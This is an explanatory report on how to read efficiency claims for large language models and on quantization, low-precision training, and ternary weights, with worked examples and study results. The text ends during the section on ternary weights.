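# Efficiency Techniques for Large Language Models and Their Effect on Capability Trends

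## What a language model costs and how to read an efficiency claim

Efficiency techniques produce output of the same quality with less computation, memory, time or money. Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, and ternary methods allow each weight only three values. Looped transformers run part of the network several times instead of storing more of it. Diffusion models generate many words at once, whereas most language models generate them one after another. These techniques matter for AI forecasts because a company that can run a model for a tenth of the price can run it ten times as often on the chips it already has, and some people who could not afford the model before now can. But the headline numbers are easy to misread. A fourfold speedup for one person on a desktop computer may disappear in a data centre because of where a language model's costs come from.

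### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, each with its own weights. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token separately. In a forward pass, the computer runs the text so far through every layer in order and computes a probability for each possible next token. An autoregressive model, the usual kind, adds one token to the text after each pass, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand passes, which must run one after another.

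Attention needs intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token. Recomputing them at each step would be very wasteful, so the software stores them in the KV cache, which grows by a fixed amount with each token. In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Singh (2026) calculates that the cache for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, takes 327,680 bytes per token at 16-bit precision, or 42 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens.

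### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. In a forward pass each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and costs about twice as much again. Hence the two standard estimates, which go back to Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

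- training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- FLOP per generated token ≈ 2 × active parameters

("Active" matters only for some models, which are discussed a few paragraphs below.) Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, so training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, and generating each token takes about 16 billion FLOP. Training uses three times as much computation per token as generation, so once a model has generated three times as many tokens as it trained on, running it has used as much computation as training it did. Popular models reach this point. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) puts total spending on inference, the running of trained models, at about the same level as training costs, and in some cases higher.

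These estimates are fairly close for short texts. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the operations one by one for two Llama 2 models at a context of 4,096 tokens and got 12% and 13% more than the formula gives. But most of what the formula omits is attention over earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text. By Singh's count, attention for Llama 3 70B at 128,000 tokens takes about 2.4 times as many FLOP as the weights do. The training formula also needs additions for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) keeps the factor of 6 for ordinary training and adds separate forward passes for the generated answers.

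In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer holds many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The weights used for a given token are called the active parameters. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) describes a Google model of this type with 26 billion weights, of which 3.8 billion are active. The active count determines the amount of arithmetic in both training and generation (*Hugging Carbon* (2026) estimates training computation this way), while the total count determines how much memory the model needs. Looped transformers need the reverse correction, because their repeated layers take up memory once but require arithmetic on every pass. A parameter count for a looped model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes the repeats.

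### Why one user waits for memory

Arithmetic is usually not what holds up a single user. Before a chip can multiply by a weight, it has to fetch that weight from memory, and for each new token it has to fetch all the active ones again. Erdil's simplest model, for a short text and a single chip, sets the time per token as the larger of two quantities:

- time to read the weights = bytes per weight × parameters ÷ memory bandwidth
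- time to do the arithmetic = 2 FLOP × parameters × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the chip can move from memory to its arithmetic units, and batch size is the number of requests it handles in the same pass. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so a pass takes as long as the slower of the two.

A dense model (one without experts) with 27 billion weights at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each occupies 54 GB. Apple's *MacBook Pro (14-inch, M5 Pro or M5 Max)* specifications list a top version with a bandwidth of 614 GB per second and up to 128 GB of memory, so the model fits. Generating each token requires reading all 54 GB once, which limits the speed to about 11 tokens per second (614 ÷ 54). Real speeds will be lower. Erdil assumes that data-centre chips sustain about 75% of their rated bandwidth, and the same fraction here would leave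 8 or 9 tokens per second. *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026), a study of models on personal devices, also includes the KV cache in the data read for each token. With 6 GB of cache, the ceiling drops from about 11 tokens per second to about 10.

For the same model, an NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre chip, can move 3.35 TB per second, enough for about 62 tokens per second. Its arithmetic units could handle over 18,000, so a single user occupies only about 1/295 of their capacity. Newer chips are not closing this gap by themselves. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold.

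When a model reads a prompt, by contrast, all the tokens are known in advance, so the chip can process them together and use each weight many times per fetch from memory. Ma and Patterson say this phase, called prefill, is often limited by the chip's arithmetic speed.

### What changes with many users

Serving many users at once makes generation more efficient, as a long prompt does for prefill. The chip fetches each weight once and applies it to every request in the batch, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so the arithmetic grows with the number of users while the weight reads stay the same. On an H100 with 16-bit weights, the arithmetic takes as long as the weight reads at a batch size of about 295. In Erdil's simple model, extra users add almost no time until the batch reaches that size, after which they slow every request without lowering the cost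 per token.

That textbook account holds for short texts but not for long ones, because each user has a separate KV cache and the chip must read all of them. For Llama 3 70B, Singh calculates that cache reads overtake weight reads at a text length of 427,000 tokens for one user, 13,400 for a batch of 32, and 1,700 for a batch of 256. Memory also runs out. The 27-billion-weight model leaves 26 GB free on an 80 GB H100. Even if its cache were as small per token as that of Llama 3 8B, 295 users would have room for fewer than 700 tokens each. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) measured throughput and found that it levels off at large batches because attention has used up the memory bandwidth.

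Large batches tend to shift the limit on generation from memory towards arithmetic, and long texts tend to shift it back. The strength of both effects depends on the design of the attention layers. Some newer designs compress the cache so heavily, with extra arithmetic, that according to Erdil their attention often becomes limited by arithmetic at ten thousand tokens. Singh's conclusion that generation is limited by memory practically everywhere therefore seems a little too strong.

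Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic at any batch size, but they save memory traffic per step mostly when batches are small. If a model uses one expert in 32 for each token, the chip reads only about 3% of the expert weights per step for a single user. A larger batch needs more of the weights because different users need different experts. If the choices of expert are random, the chip reads 64% of them for a batch of 32 and 96% for a batch of 100, according to Erdil's formula.

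### What a technique can save

"Efficiency" can refer to at least six things. Training computation and inference computation are the two FLOP counts above. Memory holds the weights and cache, and it limits which machines can run the model; modern phones typically have 8 to 16 GB (Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim, 2026, *Hyperloop Transformers*). Waiting time can mean the delay before the first token or the time until the answer is complete, and a long chain of thought before the answer lengthens both. Moving data uses energy, as does arithmetic, and Ma and Patterson treat energy as a separate constraint because power often limits what a data centre can run. Monetary cost depends on all of these and on the price of chips.

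An efficiency multiplier, the factor by which a technique cuts the resource needed for the same result, is meaningful only if the resource is named, because one change can save these resources in very different proportions. Erdil modelled Llama 3 70B on H100s rented at $2 an hour, first with 16-bit weights and then with 4-bit ones. The change shrank the weights fourfold and cut the cost per million tokens about threefold, from $0.70 to $0.23. Speed for each user rose less than 1.5-fold, from 83 to 122 tokens per second, partly because chips that share a model lose time communicating. On the laptop above, which has one chip and one user, the same change would raise the ceiling fourfold, to about 45 tokens per second.

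For the techniques at issue here, the main savings are these:

- Quantization saves memory and memory traffic, and also arithmetic time if the chip has fast circuits for the smaller format.
- Ternary weights, limited to -1, 0 and +1, save memory and memory traffic too, and push both further.
- Looping saves memory for weights, and leaves the arithmetic about the same as in an ordinary model of equal depth.
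- Diffusion saves waiting time, mostly for a single user or a few, and usually spends extra arithmetic to do it.

This list barely covers training computation. The main exception is low-precision training, a form of quantization. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic.

### Questions to put to a claim

1. Which resource does the technique save?
2. What is the baseline, and on what does it match?
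3. At what scale did the test take place?
4. At what batch size, and with how long a text?
5. Which tests show that quality held up?
6. Who did the measuring?

A matched baseline is a comparison model with the same data and the same budget of computation, memory or time. Bad baselines are probably the most common source of inflated claims, and the best evidence comes from the neighbouring field of research on optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's weights during training. Papers regularly claim that a new optimizer makes training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, retested ten of these optimizers against the usual one, AdamW, after tuning them all with equal care. None made training more than 1.4 times as fast. In a widely used recipe for a 100-million-weight model, changing a single setting of AdamW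 made training up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers.

Even a fair baseline can match a new method in some respects and differ in others. Zeitoun and colleagues compared their looped models with ordinary ones of the same depth and the same training data, and did better with half the weights. This is good evidence that looping saves memory, but not that it halves computation, since training ran at nearly the same speed. A baseline for generation speed should also use the standard accelerations, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Erdil estimates that speculative decoding can halve the time per token, so a new method that doubles the speed of one-token-at-a-time generation may be no faster than what providers already do.

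A technique's benefit can shrink or grow with scale. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, the best speedup fell from 1.4 times at 100 million weights to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew instead. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. A small experiment can therefore overstate or understate a technique's benefit, and a result at one size does not show which. Results at two or three sizes with a visible trend are much more informative.

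Batch size matters most for claims about speed. By Singh's formulas, compressing the KV cache of Llama 3 70B to an eighth of its size, at 128,000 tokens, speeds up generation 1.25-fold for one user and 4.8-fold for a batch of 32. Diffusion models instead lose their speed advantage as batches grow, because they rely on idle arithmetic units and a large batch leaves few idle. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?*, found that an accelerated hybrid of diffusion and autoregression beat an autoregressive model of similar size for a single request but lost its lead beyond batches of two to four. In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025), diffusion stopped getting faster at a batch of about 8, while the autoregressive model kept gaining up to 16. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag advertise their own diffusion model as up to four times faster, but acknowledge that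 it can cost more to serve with many simultaneous users and that Macs may not get the same speedup.

Measured quality depends heavily on the choice of test. Researchers often report perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, because it takes little compute and gives stable results. However, it does not always agree with performance on tasks. In the largest comparison by Zeitoun and colleagues, a plain looped model had slightly worse perplexity than the ordinary transformer (8.68 against 8.60) but slightly better task accuracy (53.3% against 52.8%). Average scores can also hide failures. Singh points out that methods which discard part of the KV cache can match the full model on broad benchmarks but fail abruptly on tasks whose answer depends on a discarded passage. Retention is the compressed model's score divided by the original's on the same test, so how informative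 it is also depends on the test.

It matters who took the measurements, because developers choose the hardware, the baseline and the settings when they test their own models. Peng and colleagues complain that some of the fastest diffusion models are closed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the speed comes from the method and how much from well-written software. Singh's speedups and Erdil's prices are calculated from formulas and chip specifications rather than measured. They are useful for showing how a saving depends on conditions, but they are weaker evidence of what a particular system achieves. A developer's "up to" figure is best taken as an upper limit until someone else has tested the model against a well-tuned alternative.

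## Quantization: storing and computing with fewer bits

Developers usually train language models with 16-bit numbers, most often in the BF16 format. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, while four bits can represent only 16. Quantizing a model to 4 bits therefore discards nearly all of the original precision, yet most models still work. The memory saving can be calculated from the number of bits, but developers have to test each model to find out how much quality it loses, on which tasks, and whether it runs faster.

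### From 16 bits to 4

An engineer first chooses whether to quantize the weights, the activations, the KV cache, or some combination. Weights are the easiest because they stay fixed after training. Activations, the intermediate values that layers pass to one another, are harder because they change with every input and often include a few extreme values. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner et al., 2024) found that activations are more sensitive than weights to quantization at the same number of bits. The shorthand W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4 means 4 bits for both.

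Next come a number format and a scale. The 4-bit integers run from -8 to 7, while most weights are small fractions, so the weights need rescaling. A common method splits them into groups and divides the largest magnitude in each group by 7, which gives the group's scale. Two formulas do the rest:

- stored integer = weight ÷ scale, rounded to the nearest whole number
- restored weight = stored integer × scale

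For a group of four weights, 0.9, -0.1, 0.4 and -0.7, the scale is 0.9 ÷ 7, or about 0.129:

| Weight | Weight ÷ scale | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.900 | 0 |
| -0.1 | -0.78 | -1 | -0.129 | -0.029 |
| 0.4 | 3.11 | 3 | 0.386 | -0.014 |
| -0.7 | -5.44 | -5 | -0.643 | +0.057 |

No error can exceed half the scale, about 0.064. Small weights can still have large relative errors. The weight -0.1, for example, changes by 29%. But a layer multiplies its weights by inputs and adds the products, and the errors partly cancel in the sum. If all four inputs are 1, the exact sum is 0.5 and the quantized sum is 0.514.

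Outliers cause much larger errors. Adding a fifth weight of 9.0 to the group raises the scale tenfold, to 1.29. The original four weights then come back as 1.29, 0, 0 and -1.29, so two are lost and the other two are badly wrong. In smaller groups, an outlier affects fewer weights, but each group needs its own scale, which takes up memory. One 16-bit scale for every 128 weights, a typical group size, brings storage to 4.125 bits per weight, compared with 8 bits if there were one for every four weights.

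The last step is to run the quantized model and the original on the same tests.

### The 4-bit formats

Chip makers now favour floating-point formats, whose values are closer together near zero, where most weights lie. The 4-bit version can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), by NVIDIA's engineers, compares two formats that build on it. MXFP4, an open industry standard, gives each block of 32 values an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format, gives each block of 16 values an 8-bit scale that can also take values between powers of two, and adds one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix.

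The power-of-two rule makes MXFP4 less accurate. In the example above, the ideal scale is 0.15, which maps 0.9 to the top value, 6. MXFP4 has to round this scale up to 0.25 to avoid overflow. Then 0.9 becomes 3.6, which rounds to 4 and comes back as 1.0, and the value 6 goes unused. NVFP4 can store a scale close to 0.15, so it keeps the largest value in each block nearly exact. Its blocks are also smaller, so an outlier reduces the precision of at most 15 other values instead of 31.

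| Format | Values per scale | Bits per weight, with scales | Arithmetic speed against BF16, GB200 chip | Same, GB300 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | none | 16 | 1× | 1× |
| MXFP8 | 32 | 8.25 | 2× | 2× |
| MXFP4 | 32 | 4.25 | 4× | 6× |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 4.5 | 4× | 6× |

The GB200 and GB300 are from Blackwell, the NVIDIA chip generation after the H100's. The speeds are NVIDIA's ratings for matrix multiplication alone. Because the scales also take up space, a "4-bit" model in NVFP4 is about 3.6 times smaller than the original rather than four. The 27-billion-weight model from the laptop example would take about 15 GB, or somewhat more if some layers stayed at higher precision, as they usually do.

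### Rounding a finished model

Engineers can quantize a model after training (post-training quantization), during a late stage of training (quantization-aware training), or from the start (low-precision training). According to Kumar and colleagues, engineers usually try post-training quantization first, because it takes little compute, and turn to quantization-aware training if the model's performance drops too much. Only low-precision training reduces the resources needed for pretraining itself.

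The simplest post-training method rounds every weight to the nearest allowed value. This works well at 8 bits and often fails at 3 or 4. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, did better by preserving each layer's output instead of its individual weights. They ran a small sample of text through the model, recorded the inputs X to each layer, and looked for the quantized weights Ŵ that minimize the squared error

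‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W is the original weight matrix. GPTQ goes through the matrix one column at a time. After rounding a column, the algorithm adjusts the columns that it has not yet rounded so that they cancel as much of the new error as possible. The recorded inputs determine which weights can make up for which. Models with about 175 billion weights took roughly four hours on one chip, and at 3 or 4 bits their perplexity rose only slightly.

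*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that a few weights matter far more than the rest and can't be identified by their size. Plain 3-bit rounding raised the perplexity of OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the largest 1% of weights at 16 bits reduced it only to 22.37, while keeping the 1% that multiply the largest activations at 16 bits reduced it to 11.39.

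However, mixing 3-bit and 16-bit weights in one matrix slows the chip down, so AWQ multiplies the important weights by a factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. This leaves the product unchanged but shrinks the rounding error. Suppose the weight -0.1 in the worked example is multiplied by a very large input. Scaled up by 4, the weight becomes -0.4, which rounds to -3 and comes back as -0.386. Dividing by 4 gives -0.096, so the error falls from 0.029 to 0.004. Too large a factor raises the scale of the whole group and makes the other weights less accurate, so AWQ searches for the best compromise. With every weight at 3 bits, OPT-6.7B again reached a perplexity of 11.39. Lin and colleagues also warn that GPTQ can fit its sample text too closely and do worse on other material, whereas AWQ needs only the average size of the activations.

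### Training with rounding switched on

Quantization-aware training keeps a high-precision master copy of the weights and rounds it before each forward pass, so training can find weights that still work after rounding. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change its rounded value. Developers therefore compute the gradient as if the rounding had not happened, which is called the straight-through estimator. The multiplications still run at higher precision during training, so the method saves nothing until the trained model is in use. It is also the usual way to reach weights below 2 bits.

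The Chinese company DeepSeek used this route for a large public model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company added MXFP4 rounding after pretraining for part of the attention mechanism and for the weights of the experts, which take up much of the memory. During reinforcement learning, the model generated its answers with the actual 4-bit weights it would use in deployment.

Training in 4 bits from the start is harder, because rounding errors now affect every update. Each linear layer involves three matrix multiplications, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and all of their inputs have to be in 4 bits to get the full speed. NVIDIA's method in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* has four additions to plain rounding:

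- About 15% of the linear layers, mostly the last ones, stay at higher precision.
- Gradients go through stochastic rounding. A value of 0.1, which lies between 0 and 0.5, rounds up a fifth of the time and down otherwise, so the average is right. Nearest rounding would turn it into 0 every time.
- A random Hadamard transform mixes groups of 16 values before rounding, which spreads an outlier over the group. Both inputs to the multiplication get the same transform, so it cancels out in the product.
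- Weights share scales in square blocks of 16 by 16, which gives the forward and backward passes the same rounded weights.

Removing any of these made training worse. The master weights and optimizer state stay at 32 bits, so 4-bit training does not reduce training memory fourfold.

### How well 4-bit pretraining works

NVIDIA used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, and compared it with a copy trained in 8 bits. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, stayed within 1% of the 8-bit run for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. Most task scores hardly changed. The model scored 62.58% against the 8-bit copy's 62.62% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, 92.3% against 89.1% on school mathematics, and 81.5% against 83.3% on harder mathematics. Its coding average was lower, at 56.7% against 59.5%. NVIDIA suspects this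 gap is noise, partly because one of the two coding scores dropped at the last checkpoint. That may be right, but both coding scores were lower, and coding is a large part of what people now use these models for.

Evidence from larger runs soon followed. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a smaller gap and comparable task scores for a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion active weights. NVIDIA then used NVFP4 for its largest models, including the 550-billion-weight model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which has 55 billion active weights and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues from NVIDIA, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat compared several training recipes and combined the best parts of each.

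| Model | Training tokens | Compared with | Extra loss in NVFP4 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1 trillion | BF16 | about 1.5% | *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* |
| 12B | 10 trillion | 8-bit | just over 1.5% | *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* |
| 8B, combined recipe | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% | Agrusa and colleagues |
| 30B mixture of experts, combined recipe | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% | Agrusa and colleagues |
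| Mixture of experts, 8B active | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.6% | *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* |
| 550B mixture of experts | 20 trillion | BF16, short branches | under 0.4% on average | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

The gap seems to shrink as models grow, though recipes and designs also changed. The comparison in the bottom row is weaker than the others because no second 550-billion-weight model was trained in BF16. Instead, NVIDIA took copies of the model at three points in training, switched them to BF16 and continued for 74 billion tokens. That may be too few to recover everything lost over trillions of tokens in 4 bits, and in two of the three branches the gap was still slightly wider at the end than at the start. In the third, the gap fell almost to zero, but by then training had become unstable in both precisions. Since the instability continued after the switch to BF16, 4-bit arithmetic was probably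 not sustaining it.

A small difference in loss may not affect task scores. For the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA switched a copy from 4 to 8 bits after 19 trillion tokens and trained it for another 1.6 trillion. The loss improved but the task scores did not, so NVIDIA kept the 4-bit version. Most of these tests involve NVIDIA's hybrid models, which replace most of the attention layers with more efficient Mamba layers. Some small public models from other developers also use the 4-bit format, including the one in Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026).

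MXFP4 trails NVFP4 but is catching up. In NVIDIA's test with the 8-billion-weight model, MXFP4 ended with 2.5% extra loss against NVFP4's 1.5%, and it needed 36% more training tokens to match NVFP4's loss. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA's rival AMD, addresses weights that sit near a rounding boundary and keep flipping between two values. Every 200 steps, the team moved each flipping weight to the middle of its rounding interval. This cut the extra training steps needed to reach a target loss, compared with BF16, from 20% to 5%. The runs were short, about 2 billion tokens, and the team measured the loss only every 768 steps, so the 5% amounts to a single interval between measurements. They simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on older chips and measured no speedup.

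Measured savings in training time are much smaller than the chip ratings suggest. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion weights trained about 20% faster in NVFP4 than in BF16. A speedup of that size would result if a little over a fifth of the training time became four times faster and the rest did not change. Larger models spend more of their time on matrix multiplication and probably gain more. The extra loss from NVFP4 offsets some of the speedup. In NVIDIA's comparison of the two formats, closing a gap of one percentage point took 36% more tokens. At that rate, closing a gap of 0.4 points would take about 13% more tokens, which would cancel most of a 20% speedup. That rate comes from one model and may not hold for others. Still, the evidence supports a training multiplier well below the fourfold rating, and for small models it may be close to 1.

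Short experiments are a poor guide to how well low-precision training recipes work. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. When they put every linear layer of the 8-billion-weight model into 4 bits, training seemed stable for 300 billion tokens and then diverged. Earlier work had found that a very similar recipe needed no high-precision layers, but that work used small models and short runs.

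### Do heavily trained models lose more?

Kumar and colleagues made the best-known attempt to predict quantization damage. They trained 465 small models at various precisions, mostly with 30 to 220 million weights and up to 26 billion tokens, and checked their predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion. For models that they trained in 16 bits and quantized afterwards, the extra loss followed the formula

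δ = C × (D^0.51 ÷ N^0.34) × e^(−P ÷ 0.59)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights, P the number of bits after quantization, and C a constant. Removing one bit multiplies the damage by about 5.4. Ten times as much training data multiplies it by 3.2, and ten times as many weights divide it by 2.2. The same pattern appeared with GPTQ, AWQ and plain rounding.

The data term implies that more training eventually makes the quantized model worse, because longer training improves the original model by less and less while the damage from quantization keeps growing. At 8 bits, reaching that point would take an unrealistic amount of data. At 5 bits and below, Kumar and colleagues expect it to matter for models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per weight. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900. They speculate that longer training packs more information into each weight,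 so the same quantization error destroys more of it.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, think that the amount of training data is mostly not to blame for the damage quantization does to a model. They quantized hundreds of intermediate versions of public models with up to 32 billion weights, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the damage stayed almost flat for about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate (the size of each training step), as is normal near the end of training. They then trained a small model of their own several times, lowering the learning rate after 12 to 100 billion tokens, and found about the same damage each time.

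Their case is strong, but it does not fully refute the original finding. Kumar and colleagues had also tried a different learning-rate schedule, on their smallest model, and the damage still grew with data. In the replication by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, it grew slowly for a model of 70 million weights and not at all for one of 160 million. Most likely, the number of tokens matters somewhat in small models, but the way training ends matters more, at least at the scales people use. Developers can do something about the way training ends. Higher learning rates reduced the damage without any apparent loss of quality, and so did averaging several versions of the model. Forecasters should not assume that quantization will stop working as training runs grow, or that a good result on one model guarantees a good result on its successor.

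For models that train in low precision, Kumar and colleagues proposed a second formula, in which fewer bits act like fewer weights:

effective weights = N × (1 − e^(−P ÷ γ))

Here γ is a fitted constant, and activations and the KV cache contribute similar factors. The first few bits matter a great deal, but adding more after that makes almost no difference. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) keeps this form and also counts the bits used for scales. In the theoretical analysis in *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), low precision instead acts like having less training data and adds a separate error. Kumar and colleagues had tried a version in which low precision reduces the effective amount of data, but it fitted their results less well.

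Kumar and colleagues calculated from their formula that 7 or 8 bits give the best model for a fixed training budget, if cost falls in proportion to the number of bits. NVIDIA's 4-bit runs suggest that this optimum is too high. Kumar and colleagues used a single scale for a whole matrix of activations and none of the later defences against outliers. But no one has shown that 4 bits is the optimum, since that would require comparing models of equal real cost, and real cost falls much more slowly than the number of bits.

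### Reasoning, long texts and tools

Most of these results come from measuring loss or from short benchmark questions, where a small error has little room to grow. Suppose quantization adds, on average, one fatal mistake per 10,000 tokens. A benchmark of ten-token answers would show about 0.1% damage, but a 20,000-token chain of thought would have only a 14% chance of containing no such mistake. This overstates the problem because real models notice and repair some of their mistakes, but long outputs are still more vulnerable than short ones. Tool use is similarly vulnerable, because one wrong character in a command can make a long task fail.

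SmolLM3 offers some direct evidence, because its developers released a version from each stage of training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantized these versions to 3 bits and tested them on 12 standard benchmarks. The stage that taught the model to reason made the damage from quantization much worse, while the stage that extended it to longer texts and the later fine-tuning reduced it. The benchmarks do not measure performance on long chains of thought or long documents, but they show that quantization results for a base model may not hold for the reasoning model built on it. Tests therefore need to use the model people will run. For a coding agent, that means running both the quantized and original models on complete, full-length coding tasks several times.

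Long texts are also a challenge for a quantized KV cache, because rounding makes the stored keys less distinct, and attention uses those keys to tell earlier tokens apart. Kumar and colleagues quantized the cache during training and found that it handled moderate rounding well, but that sensitivity rose sharply at around 4 to 5 bits. At 3 bits, training often failed altogether. An 8-bit cache is therefore fairly safe, but a 4-bit one needs testing on tasks that depend on details far back in the text. DeepSeek stores some of its attention data in 4 bits, but only in the indexer, which scores earlier parts of the text for relevance, and only after training the model with that rounding.

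### When fewer bits give speed

Quantizing only the weights reduces the data a chip must move but not the arithmetic it performs. The chip fetches 4-bit weights from memory, expands them to 16 bits and multiplies as before. Frantar and colleagues attribute their speedups, about 3.25-fold on one NVIDIA chip and 4.5-fold on a cheaper one, to moving less data. Lin and colleagues measured a speedup of about 3.2-fold on desktop, laptop and mobile chips, but their baseline was a widely used but slower software library, so some of the gain comes from their better code.

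Weight-only quantization therefore saves less time as batches grow. With weights in NVFP4, arithmetic on an H100 takes as long as reading the weights from memory at about 83 simultaneous requests instead of 295, and from 295 upwards the smaller weights save no time. They speed up the processing of a long prompt only slightly for the same reason. They can still help large batches indirectly by freeing memory for more users. In NVFP4, the 27-billion-weight model leaves about 65 GB of an H100 free for KV caches, up from 26 GB.

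Quantizing the cache helps most when there are many users and long texts, which is also when quantizing the weights helps least. With an 8-bit cache instead of a 16-bit one, the chip reads half as much cache data for each user at every step.

To save arithmetic as well, both weights and activations must be in a format the chip can multiply directly. Blackwell chips can multiply 4-bit numbers directly, but Hopper chips such as the H100 cannot. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) works around this by storing and sending activations in 4 bits while calculating in 8, which saves memory and communication but leaves the arithmetic at 8-bit speed. The 4-bit release of Nemotron 3 Ultra runs with 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4) on Blackwell, and with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations (W4A16) on Hopper. NVIDIA found that W4A16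 matched or beat 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8) on Hopper, despite the chip's fast 8-bit arithmetic, because the 8-bit weights left too little memory for multi-token prediction, the model's built-in way of drafting several tokens at once.

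## Ternary weights and ternary distillation

A ternary weight can take only three values, -1, 0 and +1, compared with 16 for a 4-bit weight. The model multiplies these values by a scale that many weights share. A choice among three equally common values carries log₂(3), or about 1.585, bits of information, so people often call these models "1.58-bit". Ternary storage shrinks a 27-billion-weight model to about 6 GB, but rounding weights to three values does far more damage than rounding them to 4 bits. If the formula by Kumar and colleagues held at such low precision, going from 4 bits to 1.585 would multiply the extra loss about sixtyfold. Developers therefore train or tune a model for the format instead of just rounding its weights.

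### Rounding to three values

Microsoft's BitNet b1.58, the best-known ternary design, uses a simple rule, which Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *BitNet Distillation*, also adopt:

- scale = average absolute value of the weights
- ternary weight = weight ÷ scale, rounded to the nearest whole number and clipped to between -1 and +1

For the four weights in the earlier 4-bit example, the scale is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7) ÷ 4 = 0.525:

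| Weight | Weight ÷ scale | Ternary weight | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.71 | 1 | 0.525 | -0.375 |
| -0.1 | -0.19 | 0 | 0 | +0.100 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.525 | +0.125 |
| -0.7 | -1.33 | -1 | -0.525 | +0.175 |

The first weight rounds to 2 and is then clipped to 1. The largest error is more than six times the largest in the 4-bit version. Errors can still cancel when the products are summed. If all four inputs are 1, the exact sum is 0.5 and the ternary sum is 0.525. But if the first input is 2 instead, the exact sum is 1.4 and the ternary sum is 1.05. Adding an outlier weight of 9.0 would raise the scale to 2.22 and round all four original weights to 0.

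In return, the arithmetic becomes simpler. For inputs x₁ to x₄, the result is 0.525 × (x₁ + x₃ − x₄). The computer adds the inputs whose weight is +1, subtracts those whose weight is -1, skips the rest, and multiplies once at the end. BitNet also rounds the inputs to 8-bit integers, so the additions take little compute.

Training works as in other quantization-aware methods, with high-precision master weights and the straight-through estimator. The master weight 0.4, for example, counts as +1 as long as it stays above half the scale, or 0.2625. If each training step lowers it by 0.01 and the scale doesn't change, the ternary weight stays at +1 for 13 steps and switches to 0 at the 14th. Without the straight-through estimator, the weight would never have moved, because the true gradient would have been zero throughout.

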